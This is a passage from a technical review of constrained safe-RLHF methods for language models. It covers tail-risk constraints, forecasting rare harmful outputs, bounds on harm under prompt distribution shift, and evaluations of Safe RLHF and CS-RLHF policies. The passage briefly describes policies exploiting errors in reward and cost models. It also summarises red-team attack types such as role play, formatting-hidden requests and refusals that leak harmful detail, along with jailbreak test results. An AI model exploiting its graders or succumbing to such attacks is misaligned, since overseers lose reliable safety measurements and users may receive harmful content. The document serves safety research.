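RePO reduced the flagged share to 8.5% and raised the reward model's average helpfulness score by 0.16 relative to the starting model, while Safe RLHF lowered that score by 1.20. The reward and cost models had also guided the training, so these figures may favour policies that exploit their errors. GPT-4, a more independent judge, also rated RePO's responses safe more often than Safe RLHF's, but it still judged 28% and 31% of RePO's responses unsafe. These percentages cannot be compared directly with the cost model's figures, because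 most of the prompts used in the GPT-4 evaluation came from other safety datasets.

Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the positive part alone. But the two methods also differ in whether λ can fall, and the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B was one its developers had already released. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from C⁺ and how much from a steadier penalty on harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also penalizes the positive part, and its cost model learns from absolute safety labels.

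### Constraining the whole cost distribution

RePO uses zero as a fixed boundary between safe and harmful responses. Other methods constrain the distribution of costs, especially its high end. For example, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse RLHF as optimising the average reward over the worst fraction α of responses instead of over all responses.

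*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the new policy's entire cost distribution with that of a reference policy. One cost distribution is stochastically smaller than another if, for every threshold, it has no more probability above that threshold. Equivalently, the new policy's distribution is stochastically smaller if q_new(u) ≤ q_ref(u) for every u between 0 and 1, where q_new(u) is the cost that a fraction u of the new policy's responses do not exceed, and q_ref(u) is the same quantile for the reference policy.

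RAD doesn't impose this condition directly. It requires the total improvement to reach a minimum κ:

∫ w(u) · max(q_ref(u) − q_new(u), 0) du ≥ κ

The weights w(u) set how much each part of the distribution counts. If the weights never decrease as costs rise, the weighted average of the quantiles is called a spectral risk measure. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on the highest quantiles gives CVaR. During training, RAD samples responses, estimates the quantiles from their costs, and computes a gradient using a smoothed form of optimal transport (the theory of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible).

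The constraint counts improvements and ignores deteriorations, so a policy can satisfy it while its worst responses become worse. Suppose κ = 10 and all weights are equal. A policy that lowers the cost by 12 in the bottom 90% of the distribution and raises it by 50 in the top 10% has a total improvement of 10.8 and passes. Chittepu and colleagues show that the weighted risk falls by at least κ minus the total deterioration, so the full reduction of κ is guaranteed only if the deterioration is zero. They report that the deterioration typically approaches zero as training converges, but the constraint doesn't enforce this. The policy in this example would fail if all the weight were on the top 10%.

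Even complete dominance has two limitations. First, it is measured against the reference policy. In the experiments, this was an instruction-tuned model whose responses the cost model classified as safe only 55% of the time, so dominance guarantees only that at most 45% of the new policy's responses are unsafe. Second, it compares the costs of all prompts pooled together. Suppose the reference policy's responses to two prompts cost −10 and +5, and a new policy's responses cost +4 and −11. The new policy has the stochastically smaller cost distribution, although its response to the first prompt has become harmful.

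The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model and test prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, which also provided the preference data for the reward and cost models. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 88% to 97% of RAD's, depending on the weights. The CVaR version of RAD had the highest rate, while the version with equal weights did not improve on Safe RLHF, at 92%. The CVaR version had lower costs in the tail than Safe RLHF, but its average cost was higher and its responses scored lower for helpfulness on the reward model. Four other versions, including the one with equal weights, were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

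On HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests from outside the training data, GPT-4o mini rated the response from RAD's CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 29% of cases and more harmful in 25%, with the rest tied. The gap was somewhat wider for the version with exponential weights, at 28% against 20%. These differences are modest, but they suggest that some of RAD's benefit extends beyond P.

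### Constraining every prompt

*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory for constraints that must hold with probability one over the data distribution. For a language model, this would mean meeting the limit on every prompt from P, except for a set of probability zero. Developers can enforce the limit only on a sample of prompts, so the question is whether it also holds on the rest of P.

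For average constraints, the previous section's answer relied on uniform convergence, meaning that sample averages are close to true averages for every model in the class at once. Boero and colleagues use a small example to show why this is not enough when a constraint must hold for every input. The task is to choose the number θ closest to 1 that satisfies θ ≤ x for every possible data value x between 0 and 1. Since x can be arbitrarily close to 0, the correct answer is θ = 0. A learner who sees N examples will choose the smallest of them.

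If x is uniformly distributed, the smallest of N examples is usually about 1/N, and the error shrinks quickly as N grows. But if the probability of a value below x falls off like e^(−1/x) near zero, the smallest of a thousand examples is typically around 0.14 and the smallest of a million around 0.07, so a thousand times more data only halves the error. Averages converge at the usual rate in both cases, but the correct answer depends on extreme values, and an average gives little information about those.

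The learner's choice in this example breaks the constraint only when x is below the smallest sampled value, which seldom happens. More generally, uniform convergence for the share of data points that violate the constraint still bounds how often violations occur. But the value of the objective can converge slowly, because the learner does better than any model that truly meets the constraint by violating it in regions it has not sampled. For the same reason, a policy that meets the limit on every training prompt could look more helpful than a truly safe one. For networks the size of a language model, the bound on the frequency of violations would also have the weakness described earlier, since it grows with the network's flexibility.

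In place of the single multiplier of Safe RLHF, this approach gives each data point z its own multiplier λ(z). At the optimum,

λ(z) = (sensitivity of the solution to the constraint at z) / (probability of z)

Training therefore gives extra weight to rare points where the constraint is hard to satisfy. Boero and colleagues show that if no multiplier exceeds γ, the optimal values of the sampled and true dual problems differ by at most 2ζ₀ + γζ with high probability, where ζ₀ and ζ are the uniform-convergence errors for the objective and the constraint. In the example with θ, all the weight falls on the single point x = 0, so the multiplier is infinite and the bound doesn't apply.

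The remedy is to clip the multipliers at γ, which is equivalent to relaxing the limit at each point z by an amount u(z) ≥ 0 and adding γ times the average relaxation to the objective. A penalty of this form tends to relax a few constraints and leave the others intact. But the points with the largest multipliers are the rare and difficult ones, so clipping stops strictly enforcing the limit where a safety constraint may matter most. If each u(z) is as small as possible, the penalty becomes γ times the average positive part of the violation. RePO's penalty has the same form once λ reaches its cap. In both methods, safe responses cannot offset the penalty for a harmful one, but a large enough gain in helpfulness can.

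Boero and colleagues tested the approach on a classifier that predicts whether a workflow of AI agents will solve a coding problem. Most of the training data came from the MBPP problem set, and a minority came from HumanEval. Compared with training on the average loss, the clipped version improved accuracy on HumanEval by 10.0%, but on MBPP it reduced accuracy by 0.7% and increased the loss by 41.1%. The experiment supports the prediction about reweighting, but it did not involve a chat model or harmful responses.

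### When a stricter constraint costs too much

How much a stricter constraint reduces performance depends on the task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stronger constraints, including ones based on CVaR, on a robot navigating among many hazards. As they tightened each constraint, the robot's return fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst episodes stayed above about 130, more than five times the budget. On simulated running tasks with speed limits, several methods brought the average cost of the worst episodes within budget without a collapse in return. One of these methods was ordinary Lagrangian training with a lower budget, which corresponds to a larger safety margin d in Safe RLHF.

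Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail control works when the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. Language models may be closer to the running tasks, because they can refuse any request and can answer most ordinary requests both safely and helpfully. RePO's results fit this explanation. Tail control would then reduce helpfulness mainly on borderline requests, where the policy may refuse something harmless.

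### Rare harms at scale

Stricter constraints can reduce frequent harm, but rare harm is difficult to train against and to measure. If a test on 4,000 prompts finds no harmful responses, the harm rate could still be as high as about 0.075% at 95% confidence, by the zero-failure formula from the previous section. At that rate, ten million prompts a day from the same distribution would produce about 7,500 harmful responses.

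At this rate, a training batch of 128 responses contains no harmful response 91% of the time, so a penalty like RePO's usually has no harmful response to penalize. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by sampling low-reward responses more often during training, so that rare failures contribute to more updates.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small tests to much larger numbers of queries. They estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a response shows the behaviour in question. Even when every test query has a low p, they can estimate the highest p in a larger set from how the highest values grow with the number of queries.

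The method converts each p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ. Suppose that the top 1% of queries have p of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have p of at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third each time the share falls by a factor of ten. The top 0.01% would then have p of at least about 0.2%, and the top 0.001% at least about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries could thus be enough to forecast a query that produces harm one time in 60, although the test would probably not contain one.

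They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote the requests, so the results apply to that synthetic distribution, not to ordinary users' prompts. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the sampled queries had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

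Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as p, because it can be computed in a single pass through the model. Harmful instructions can take many other forms, so the true risk may be higher. A smaller test used sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and had an average logarithmic error of only 0.17, but sampling many responses to every query takes a lot of compute.

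In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare harmful responses. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method can estimate harm probabilities near 10⁻⁴ from 500 responses, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct sampling needs. It requires access to the model's weights, and its accuracy depends on the automatic judge that identifies harm.

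In tests on 313 harmful requests without any special attack, Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, the model gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. Ordinary rewording can also make a harmful response more likely. When a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was reworded in 25 ways, the probability that another model, Qwen2.5-7B, would respond harmfully rose from 0.0002 to as much as 0.45.

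Angell and colleagues then used 30% of these paraphrased requests to predict the highest harm probabilities in the other 70%, with good accuracy. However, they split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, so nearly every original request would have had paraphrases in both parts. This makes the result weaker evidence about new requests.

Other methods need fewer samples because they search for the inputs that cause failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that measuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ to within about 10% takes ten million random samples. On maths problems generated from templates, they found that failures clustered on a few inputs. In one template, 82% of a model's errors involved the fraction 2/7. By learning where failures occur, sampling there more often and correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling, they needed up to 156 times fewer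 samples. Harmful responses may cluster similarly, but free-form requests have no short list of parameters to search.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of severe behaviour without such a list or access to the model's weights. They move towards more severe behaviour in stages and multiply the conditional probabilities of the stages, which takes as few as 200 evaluations. But they measured excessively long and repetitive output, not harm, and drew their prompts from an artificial distribution over tokens. They state that their probabilities do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

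Estimates of very small probabilities can also be wrong with no sign of error. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods for estimating the probability of rare events in small transformers, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Methods that searched over inputs often found no triggering input for the rarest events and returned zero, while another method tended to overestimate. The best method depended on how heavily the comparison penalised underestimates. An estimate of zero in a safety test may therefore mean only that the search missed the inputs that trigger a harmful response.

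Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. They suggest using past queries or a small public trial to make this assumption more realistic. They acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model and that users may start using it in new settings, but their experiments cover neither case.

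## How much a change in the mix of prompts can raise harm

A policy can become more harmful after release without changing if users start sending more of the prompts it handles badly. The shift gap, C(Q) − C(P), measures this effect. Three standard inequalities limit how large the gap can be, based on how far Q is from P.

Let h(x) be the probability that a fixed policy responds harmfully to prompt x. The harm rates in training and in use are

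H(P) = Σ P(x)h(x) and H(Q) = Σ Q(x)h(x)

The same h(x) appears in both sums. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcomes doesn't. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from concept shift, in which the relation changes. Concept shift would occur here if the developer updated the policy or people changed their minds about what counts as harmful.

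The inequalities also hold for a modelled cost between 0 and 1, such as the share of responses that the cost model flags. In that case they limit only the shift gap, and the cost-model gap is added to it.

### Three bounds

The difference H(Q) − H(P) equals Σ (Q(x) − P(x))h(x). Only prompts that are more common under Q than under P can push this sum up, and h(x) is at most 1. The sum therefore can't exceed the total extra probability that Q gives to those prompts. This total is the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), which is the share of traffic that would have to change to turn P into Q. Hence

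H(Q) ≤ H(P) + TV(P, Q)

*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a version for learned models that adds one term for the finite training sample and another for any change in the correct labels.

The next bound uses the density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times more probable a prompt is in use than in training. Since H(Q) = Σ P(x)w(x)h(x), replacing every ratio with the largest one, w_max, gives

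H(Q) ≤ w_max · H(P)

The last bound treats the increase in harm as a covariance. The average of w(x) under P is 1, so H(Q) − H(P) is the covariance, under P, between the density ratio and the harm. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality). The variance of the density ratio is called the chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ (Q(x) − P(x))²/P(x), so

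H(Q) ≤ H(P) + √(χ² · V)

where V is the variance of harm under P. The simplest choice for V is the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome, H(P)(1 − H(P)), because it requires only the harm rate. The variance of h(x) from prompt to prompt also works and is never larger, but estimating it takes several responses per prompt.

### One shift, three answers

Suppose 2% of the prompts in P belong to a risky category, such as questions about drug doses. The policy responds harmfully to 5% of these prompts and to no others, so H(P) is 0.1%. After release, the category grows to 10% of traffic, while the mix of prompts within the category and the mix outside it stay the same. The harm rate rises to 10% × 5% = 0.5%.

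- **Total variation:** 8% of traffic has changed, so the bound is 0.1% + 8% = 8.1%.
- **Density ratio:** The ratio is 5 inside the category and about 0.92 outside it. The bound is 5 × 0.1% = 0.5%, which is exactly the true rate.
- **Chi-squared:** χ² is 0.08²/0.02 + 0.08²/0.98, or about 0.327, and V is 0.001 × 0.999. The square root of their product is about 0.018, so the bound is about 1.9%.

The bounds differ because each covers every shift of a given size, including shifts much worse than this one. Harm would reach 8.1% if all the extra traffic were prompts that always lead to harm. It would reach 1.9% if the harm came from a few prompts that always cause it and those prompts alone became 19 times as common, a shift with the same χ². The density-ratio bound is exact here because all the harm lies in the category that grew the most.

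Knowing more about the policy tightens the other two bounds. If no prompt has more than a 5% chance of a harmful response, we can multiply the total variation distance by 5%, and the total variation bound falls to 0.1% + 0.4% = 0.5%. If every prompt in the category has the same 5% chance, the variance of h(x) is 0.000049, and the chi-squared bound also falls to 0.5%.

The density-ratio bound isn't always the lowest. Suppose H(P) is again 0.1%, but the developer doesn't know which prompts cause the harm, and one category of prompts grows from 0.01% to 1% of traffic. The largest density ratio is now 100.

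| Bound on the harm rate under Q | Category grows from 2% to 10% | Category grows from 0.01% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 8.1% | 1.1% |
| Density ratio | 0.5% | 10% |
| Chi-squared | 1.9% | 3.2% |

All three hold at once, so a developer can use whichever is lowest.

### Why signed costs are different

The density-ratio bound fails for Safe RLHF's raw cost scores because they can be negative. In Peng and colleagues' example, two equally common prompts have costs of −10 and +5, for an average of −2.5. If the second prompt makes up 90% of traffic under Q, the average rises to +3.5. The largest density ratio is 1.8, so the bound gives 1.8 × (−2.5) = −4.5, far below the true average. The derivation replaces every ratio with the largest one, which is sure not to lower the sum only if no cost is negative. Here it also gives extra weight to the very safe responses, with their cost of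 −10, and this pulls the sum down.

A developer who knows the lowest possible score can subtract it from every score, apply the bound and add it back. In this example that gives 1.8 × 7.5 − 10 = 3.5, the correct answer. The total variation bound also works for scores that can be negative if the distance is multiplied by their range, but Safe RLHF's scores have no fixed range. The chi-squared bound requires only their variance, so it is the easiest of the three to apply to raw scores.

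### What a developer has to know about Q

The total variation bound depends only on how much of the traffic has changed, not on which prompts account for the change. The density-ratio bound depends on the largest ratio over all prompts, however rare. The chi-squared bound depends on an average of squared ratios, so an extreme ratio matters less if the prompts that have it are rare.

A developer can't estimate any of these by counting exact prompts, because two large samples of long prompts may have hardly any in common even if they come from the same distribution. The developer has to sort prompts into categories and compare each category's share in training with its share in use. This gives the right density ratios only if the mix of prompts within each category stays the same.

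H(P) is also an estimate, and the density ratio multiplies its error. If a test of 299 prompts produces no harmful responses, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the harm rate under P is below 1%. If density ratios can be as high as 5, this shows only that the rate under Q is below 5%. To show that the rate under Q is below 1%, we would need to show that the rate under P is below 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 prompts with no harmful responses.

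Prompts that P never produces are a harder problem because their density ratio is infinite, which makes χ² infinite too. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) defines the chi-squared divergence only when everything possible under the shifted distribution is also possible under the original one. The total variation distance stays finite, but the bound based on it counts every new prompt as harmful. That bound is at least 5% if 5% of users write in a language absent from P, and it exceeds 100% if all the prompts are new.

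A bound for new prompts has to assume that they resemble old ones in some respect. Suppose there is a measure of distance between prompts such that h(x) changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

H(Q) ≤ H(P) + L · W(P, Q)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn P into Q. W can be small even if P and Q have no prompts in common. The difficulty is finding a measure for which L is small. As Angell and colleagues' paraphrases showed, two prompts with nearly the same meaning can have very different values of h(x).

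### Reweighting by known shares

A developer who knows the share of each category in use can estimate H(Q) instead of bounding it. If h_g is the average harm rate in category g, and Q(g) is the category's share of traffic, then

H(Q) = Σ Q(g) · h_g

This is a simple case of importance weighting, in which each test result is multiplied by its density ratio before averaging. Liu, Tang and colleagues note in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) that the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the average under the new distribution. But it can be imprecise, because the results with the largest weights often come from categories with few test prompts.

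In the drug-dose example, a test of 4,000 prompts from P would contain about 80 from the risky category. If the policy responds harmfully to four of them, the estimate of H(Q) is 10% × 5% = 0.5%. But the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for four out of 80 runs from 1.4% to 12.3%, so even if the rest of the traffic is harmless, H(Q) could be from about 0.14% to 1.2%. A better test would draw more prompts from the risky category and correct for the oversampling when averaging. With 2,000 risky prompts and the same 5% harm rate, the range would narrow to roughly 0.4% to 0.6%.

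Giguere and colleagues (2022) brought this idea into Seldonian safety tests. Their Shifty algorithms test a model against the population expected after a change in the shares of different groups, which they call demographic shift. If the new shares are known, the test can reweight its data. If only ranges are known, it has to use the worst-case shares within those ranges. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, repeated the experiments with the original code. They summarise the main claim as being that, given enough training data, the fairness guarantees hold after the shift without a loss of performance.

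A developer could make the same change to the safety test in HC-RLHF, although Chittepu and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work. If the developer expects the risky category to make up between 2% and 15% of traffic, the test would assume 15%, since the category is more harmful than the rest. The upper end of the interval from 80 prompts is 12.3%, so the limit on H(Q) would be 15% × 12.3%, or about 1.8%, plus an allowance for harm outside the category.

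Reweighting by each category's share of prompts assumes that the harm rate within each category stays the same. Suppose 5% of drug-dose questions always lead to harm and the rest never do. If the dangerous questions grow to 10% of the category, the category's harm rate doubles, but reweighting misses the increase because the category's share hasn't changed.

### How tight the bounds are on real data

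Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, tested bounds of this type on classifiers. Their question was whether a classifier that treats two groups equally in one population still does so in another. One of their fairness measures is the difference between the groups in the share of people who receive a positive classification. For covariate shift, they apply the chi-squared bound to each group separately and add the results:

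new difference ≤ old difference + Σ √(β_g(1 − β_g) · variance of the density ratio in group g)

Here β_g is the share of positive classifications in group g. Since β_g(1 − β_g) is largest at one half, the bound is loosest for groups in which about half the classifications are positive. Harm rates are usually far from one half, which makes the bound tighter. But at low rates the square root makes the possible increase large compared with the starting rate, as in the rise from 0.1% to 1.9% above.

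Chen and colleagues derive another bound for label shift, in which the proportions of actual positives and negatives change but the typical members of each class stay the same. The share of a group classified as positive then changes by the shift in those proportions times the difference between the classifier's true and false positive rates. The analogous calculation for prompts multiplies the growth in the risky category's share by the difference in harm rates. In the example, this gives 0.08 × (5% − 0%) = 0.4 percentage points, which is the true increase.

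They compared the bounds with US census data on about 1.6 million people, using simple classifiers that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. When they moved classifiers from one state to another, the covariate-shift bound on this fairness measure was useful only at some classification thresholds. When they applied classifiers trained on 2014 data to the same state in 2018, the label-shift bound was higher than the real change but of the same order of magnitude. Neither type of shift occurred in pure form, so the bounds' assumptions held only approximately.

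The census data had ten features per person, and prompts vary in far more ways. A chi-squared divergence measured over the prompts themselves would therefore probably be much larger. Measuring it over a few categories of prompts instead could miss changes that affect harm.

### What no method can infer from P

A developer might hope to do better by using the prompts users send. Suppose the developer has human judgements of harm for responses to prompts from P, and a log of users' prompts from Q with no judgements. Could a good enough algorithm predict which logged prompts lead to harm?

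Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied this problem for classifiers in general. They considered three assumptions:

- Covariate shift holds, so the correct label for an input is the same under both distributions.
- The two distributions of inputs are close, as measured by a distance that compares only certain sets of inputs.
- Some classifier in the class being learned has a low error on both distributions.

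Closeness and a good shared classifier are together enough for learning to succeed. But if either is missing, assuming covariate shift doesn't make up for it. For any algorithm and any number of examples, there is then a case in which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half of the new inputs, which is no better than guessing.

The proof constructs two possible worlds with the same labelled examples and the same unlabelled inputs, but opposite correct labels for the new inputs. The algorithm receives the same data in both worlds, so it makes the same predictions. Its error rates on the new inputs in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, and at least one of them must be at least one half.

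A fixed policy automatically satisfies the covariate shift assumption, but this result shows that the assumption helps little. No test on P could distinguish two policies that respond identically to every prompt from P, even if one is harmless on the new prompts in Q and the other is harmful on all of them.

The restricted distance can also be misleading. In one of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, the training and new inputs alternate along a line. With 1,000 of each, the shares of the two sets that fall in any interval differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a comparison by intervals would find almost no shift. But the sets have no points in common, so their total variation distance is 1. All the training points have one label and all the new points have the other. A classifier that splits the line at a threshold can therefore be right on every training point and wrong on almost all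 the new ones. A developer who compares prompts by length, topic or other broad features could likewise find no difference between P and Q when the harm depends on other features.

Reweighting the training data doesn't solve this either. In another pair of examples, the labelled inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the new inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Ordinary training chooses a classifier that labels all the new inputs 0, while reweighted training concentrates on the labelled inputs above 0.9 and chooses one that labels all the new inputs 1. Reweighting therefore cuts the error on the new inputs from 100% to zero if their correct label is 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if their correct label is 0. The available data are the same in both cases, so they can't show which label is correct.

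These are worst cases, and real prompts have more structure. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, but that in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled. That would suit a developer with many logged prompts and few human judgements, provided the assumptions hold. Labelling some responses to prompts from Q avoids the problem, but developers can usually do this only once people have started using the model.

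### Constraints over a set of distributions

Instead of bounding the effect of a shift after training, a developer can train against a whole set U of possible prompt distributions:

max over Q in U of C(Q) ≤ limit

This is a distributionally robust constraint. What it requires of the policy depends on the set.

If U contains every mixture of a few categories, the policy must meet the limit on each category separately. The average over a mixture lies between the categories' averages, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst category. In the drug-dose example, the policy would fail a 1% limit for all mixtures, because its harm rate within the risky category is 5%. If each prompt is its own category, the limit applies to the expected cost of every prompt individually.

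If U contains every Q whose density ratio is at most r, the worst case is the average cost over the worst 1/r of prompts. This is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) from the previous section, applied to each prompt's expected cost. A limit on the CVaR of the worst 10% of prompts therefore also limits the average cost after any shift that makes no prompt more than ten times as common. Unlike the simple density-ratio bound, this limit holds even when some costs are negative.

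If U contains every Q with a chi-squared divergence of at most ρ from P, it is enough to require

average cost + √ρ · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ limit

HC-RLHF trains under a constraint of the same form, with a factor κ of about 0.5 in the earlier example. If the cost statistics were exact, this would cover every shift with χ² up to 0.25, somewhat less than the 0.327 in the drug-dose example. But Chittepu and colleagues chose κ to allow for sampling error, so a developer can't also rely on that margin to cover a shift. Safe RLHF's fixed margin works similarly. If costs average −3 with a standard deviation of 5, the average stays at or below zero under any shift with χ² up to 0.36.

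All these sets contain only prompts that P can produce. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, go further by assuming a particular kind of change. Their examples include microscope images of cells from different hospitals, where colours and staining vary but the diagnosis doesn't. They learn a function that turns an image from one hospital into one that could have come from another, then require the classifier to give both the same label. If the function describes every difference between hospitals, a classifier that meets this constraint performs equally well at all hospitals, including new ones. The method improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on several image benchmarks.

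For a language model, the function might translate or rephrase a prompt, and the constraint would require that the response not become more harmful as a result. The guarantee would cover only changes the function can produce. Robey and colleagues point out that generalising to arbitrary new domains is impossible, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

Training for the worst case can also make a model worse in ordinary use. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, explain that a common version of robust training gives each example a weight that grows exponentially with its loss, so a few mislabelled examples can dominate. Under a cost constraint, harmless prompts that the cost model wrongly scores as very harmful could dominate in the same way, and the policy would learn to refuse them. Zhu and colleagues reduce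 the weight of examples that look unrepresentative of the target distribution. Their method addresses a shift in the training responses, some of which come from other language models, not a shift in prompts.

### Robust preference training is not a limit on harm

Several recent methods apply distributional robustness to preference training. Most build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) minimise the DPO loss under the worst distribution in a set around the training data. Each data point consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one, so the set can include changes in prompts as well as in preferences. The method has two versions, one that defines the set by Wasserstein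 distance and one that uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is based on the logarithm of the density ratio.

Xu and colleagues' main theorems show that, with high probability, the distance between the parameters learned from n examples and those that unlimited data would give shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4). Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. They assume that the logarithm of a response's probability is, up to a constant for each prompt, a linear function of known features, and that the data vary enough under every distribution in the set. Sahu and Wells later proved that the robust versions can match ordinary DPO's rate of n^(−1/2).

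These theorems show that training finds approximately the right parameters for the robust objective, but not that a policy with those parameters is safe. The objective doesn't measure or limit the harm in the policy's responses, and the DPO loss depends only on how the policy's probabilities for the two responses in each pair compare with those of the starting model. A policy could favour the harmless response in every pair, under every distribution in the set, and still usually produce a harmful response that appears in none of the pairs.

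The experiments also measured outcomes other than harm. Xu and colleagues trained small models on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then tested them with preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. The robust versions held up while ordinary DPO got worse. In a larger test, the Kullback-Leibler version raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score for following instructions from 0.62 to as much as 0.75, but the model's score on a test of multistep reasoning fell from 0.44 to 0.36 or lower. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies robustness to spans of text within a response, and its gains are on maths problems whose wording or symbols have changed. To limit harm under a changed mix of prompts, a developer has to apply the worst case to the cost constraint itself and then test the finished policy against it.

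## Safe RLHF models tested on prompts outside training

A developer can measure the harm under a new Q, rather than bound it, by running the finished policy on prompts from outside training. Published tests of Safe RLHF policies report unsafe response rates from 2% to 82%. The tests used different prompts and judges, and sometimes different trained copies of the model, so each figure means little unless the reader knows which Q it was measured on.

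### The original evaluation

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small open model from 2023, and named the policies from their three rounds Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Their test set had three parts:

- prompts designed for the 14 harm categories
- prompts from public datasets that the team had kept out of training
- 10% of the prompts from each phase of red teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its failures

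Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to this set harmful, and only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's.

The improvement is large, but the test prompts were fairly close to the training prompts. The first round of training also used mainly public safety datasets, and annotators had labeled the training data with the same 14 categories. The same researchers wrote the red-team prompts used in the test and the other 90% of the red-team prompts, which were available for training.

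In each round, the researchers red-teamed the previous round's policy, so the test set contained no attacks designed to break Beaver-v3. They sorted the successful attacks into four types. In one type, the model refused but included harmful detail in the refusal, as when Beaver-v1 declined to name an ideal murder weapon and then compared knives with guns. The others used role play, asked for the advantages of something harmful, or hid the request inside a formatting instruction. Beaver-v3 refused the published examples, but it had trained on prompts of these types, so its refusals are weak evidence of how it would respond to other types of attack.

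The 2.45% is also an average over the three parts of the prompt set. If red-team prompts made up a tenth of the set and led to all the harmful responses, 24.5% of the responses to those prompts would be harmful.

The cost model's accuracy on test responses fell from 95.62% in the first round to 84.54% in the second, and was 85.88% in the third. The drop coincided with the first red-team prompts, but the policy had also changed, and its remaining harmful responses may have been harder to recognise. The cost model was wrong about 14% of the time in the third round, too often to confirm a harm rate of 2.45% without the crowdworkers' labels.

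### CS-RLHF and a new set of prompts

*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, revised in 2026, replaces two parts of Safe RLHF. The new cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses with safe or unsafe labels, and its output is a probability between 0 and 1. The new objective has a fixed penalty weight λ instead of one that changes during training:

maximise E[R] − λ · max(E[C] − d, 0)

Unlike RePO, CS-RLHF takes the positive part of the average, so very safe responses can still offset harmful ones.

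The CS-RLHF team tested its policy on held-out prompts from the collection that had supplied the training data for CS-RLHF's cost model. A human expert wrote about 2,280 of the collection's 3,680 prompt-response pairs, and 550 came from the Safe RLHF data. The held-out prompts were therefore close to the cost model's training data, and probably further from Safe RLHF's training prompts.

On 120 of these prompts, labelled as jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past safety training), the Safe RLHF policy gave 98 unsafe responses and the CS-RLHF policy gave 14. The figure of 14 may be too low, because the CS-RLHF cost model that scored the responses had also guided that policy's training. Some of the prompts have no disguise, such as a published example that asks the model how to launder money through a business.

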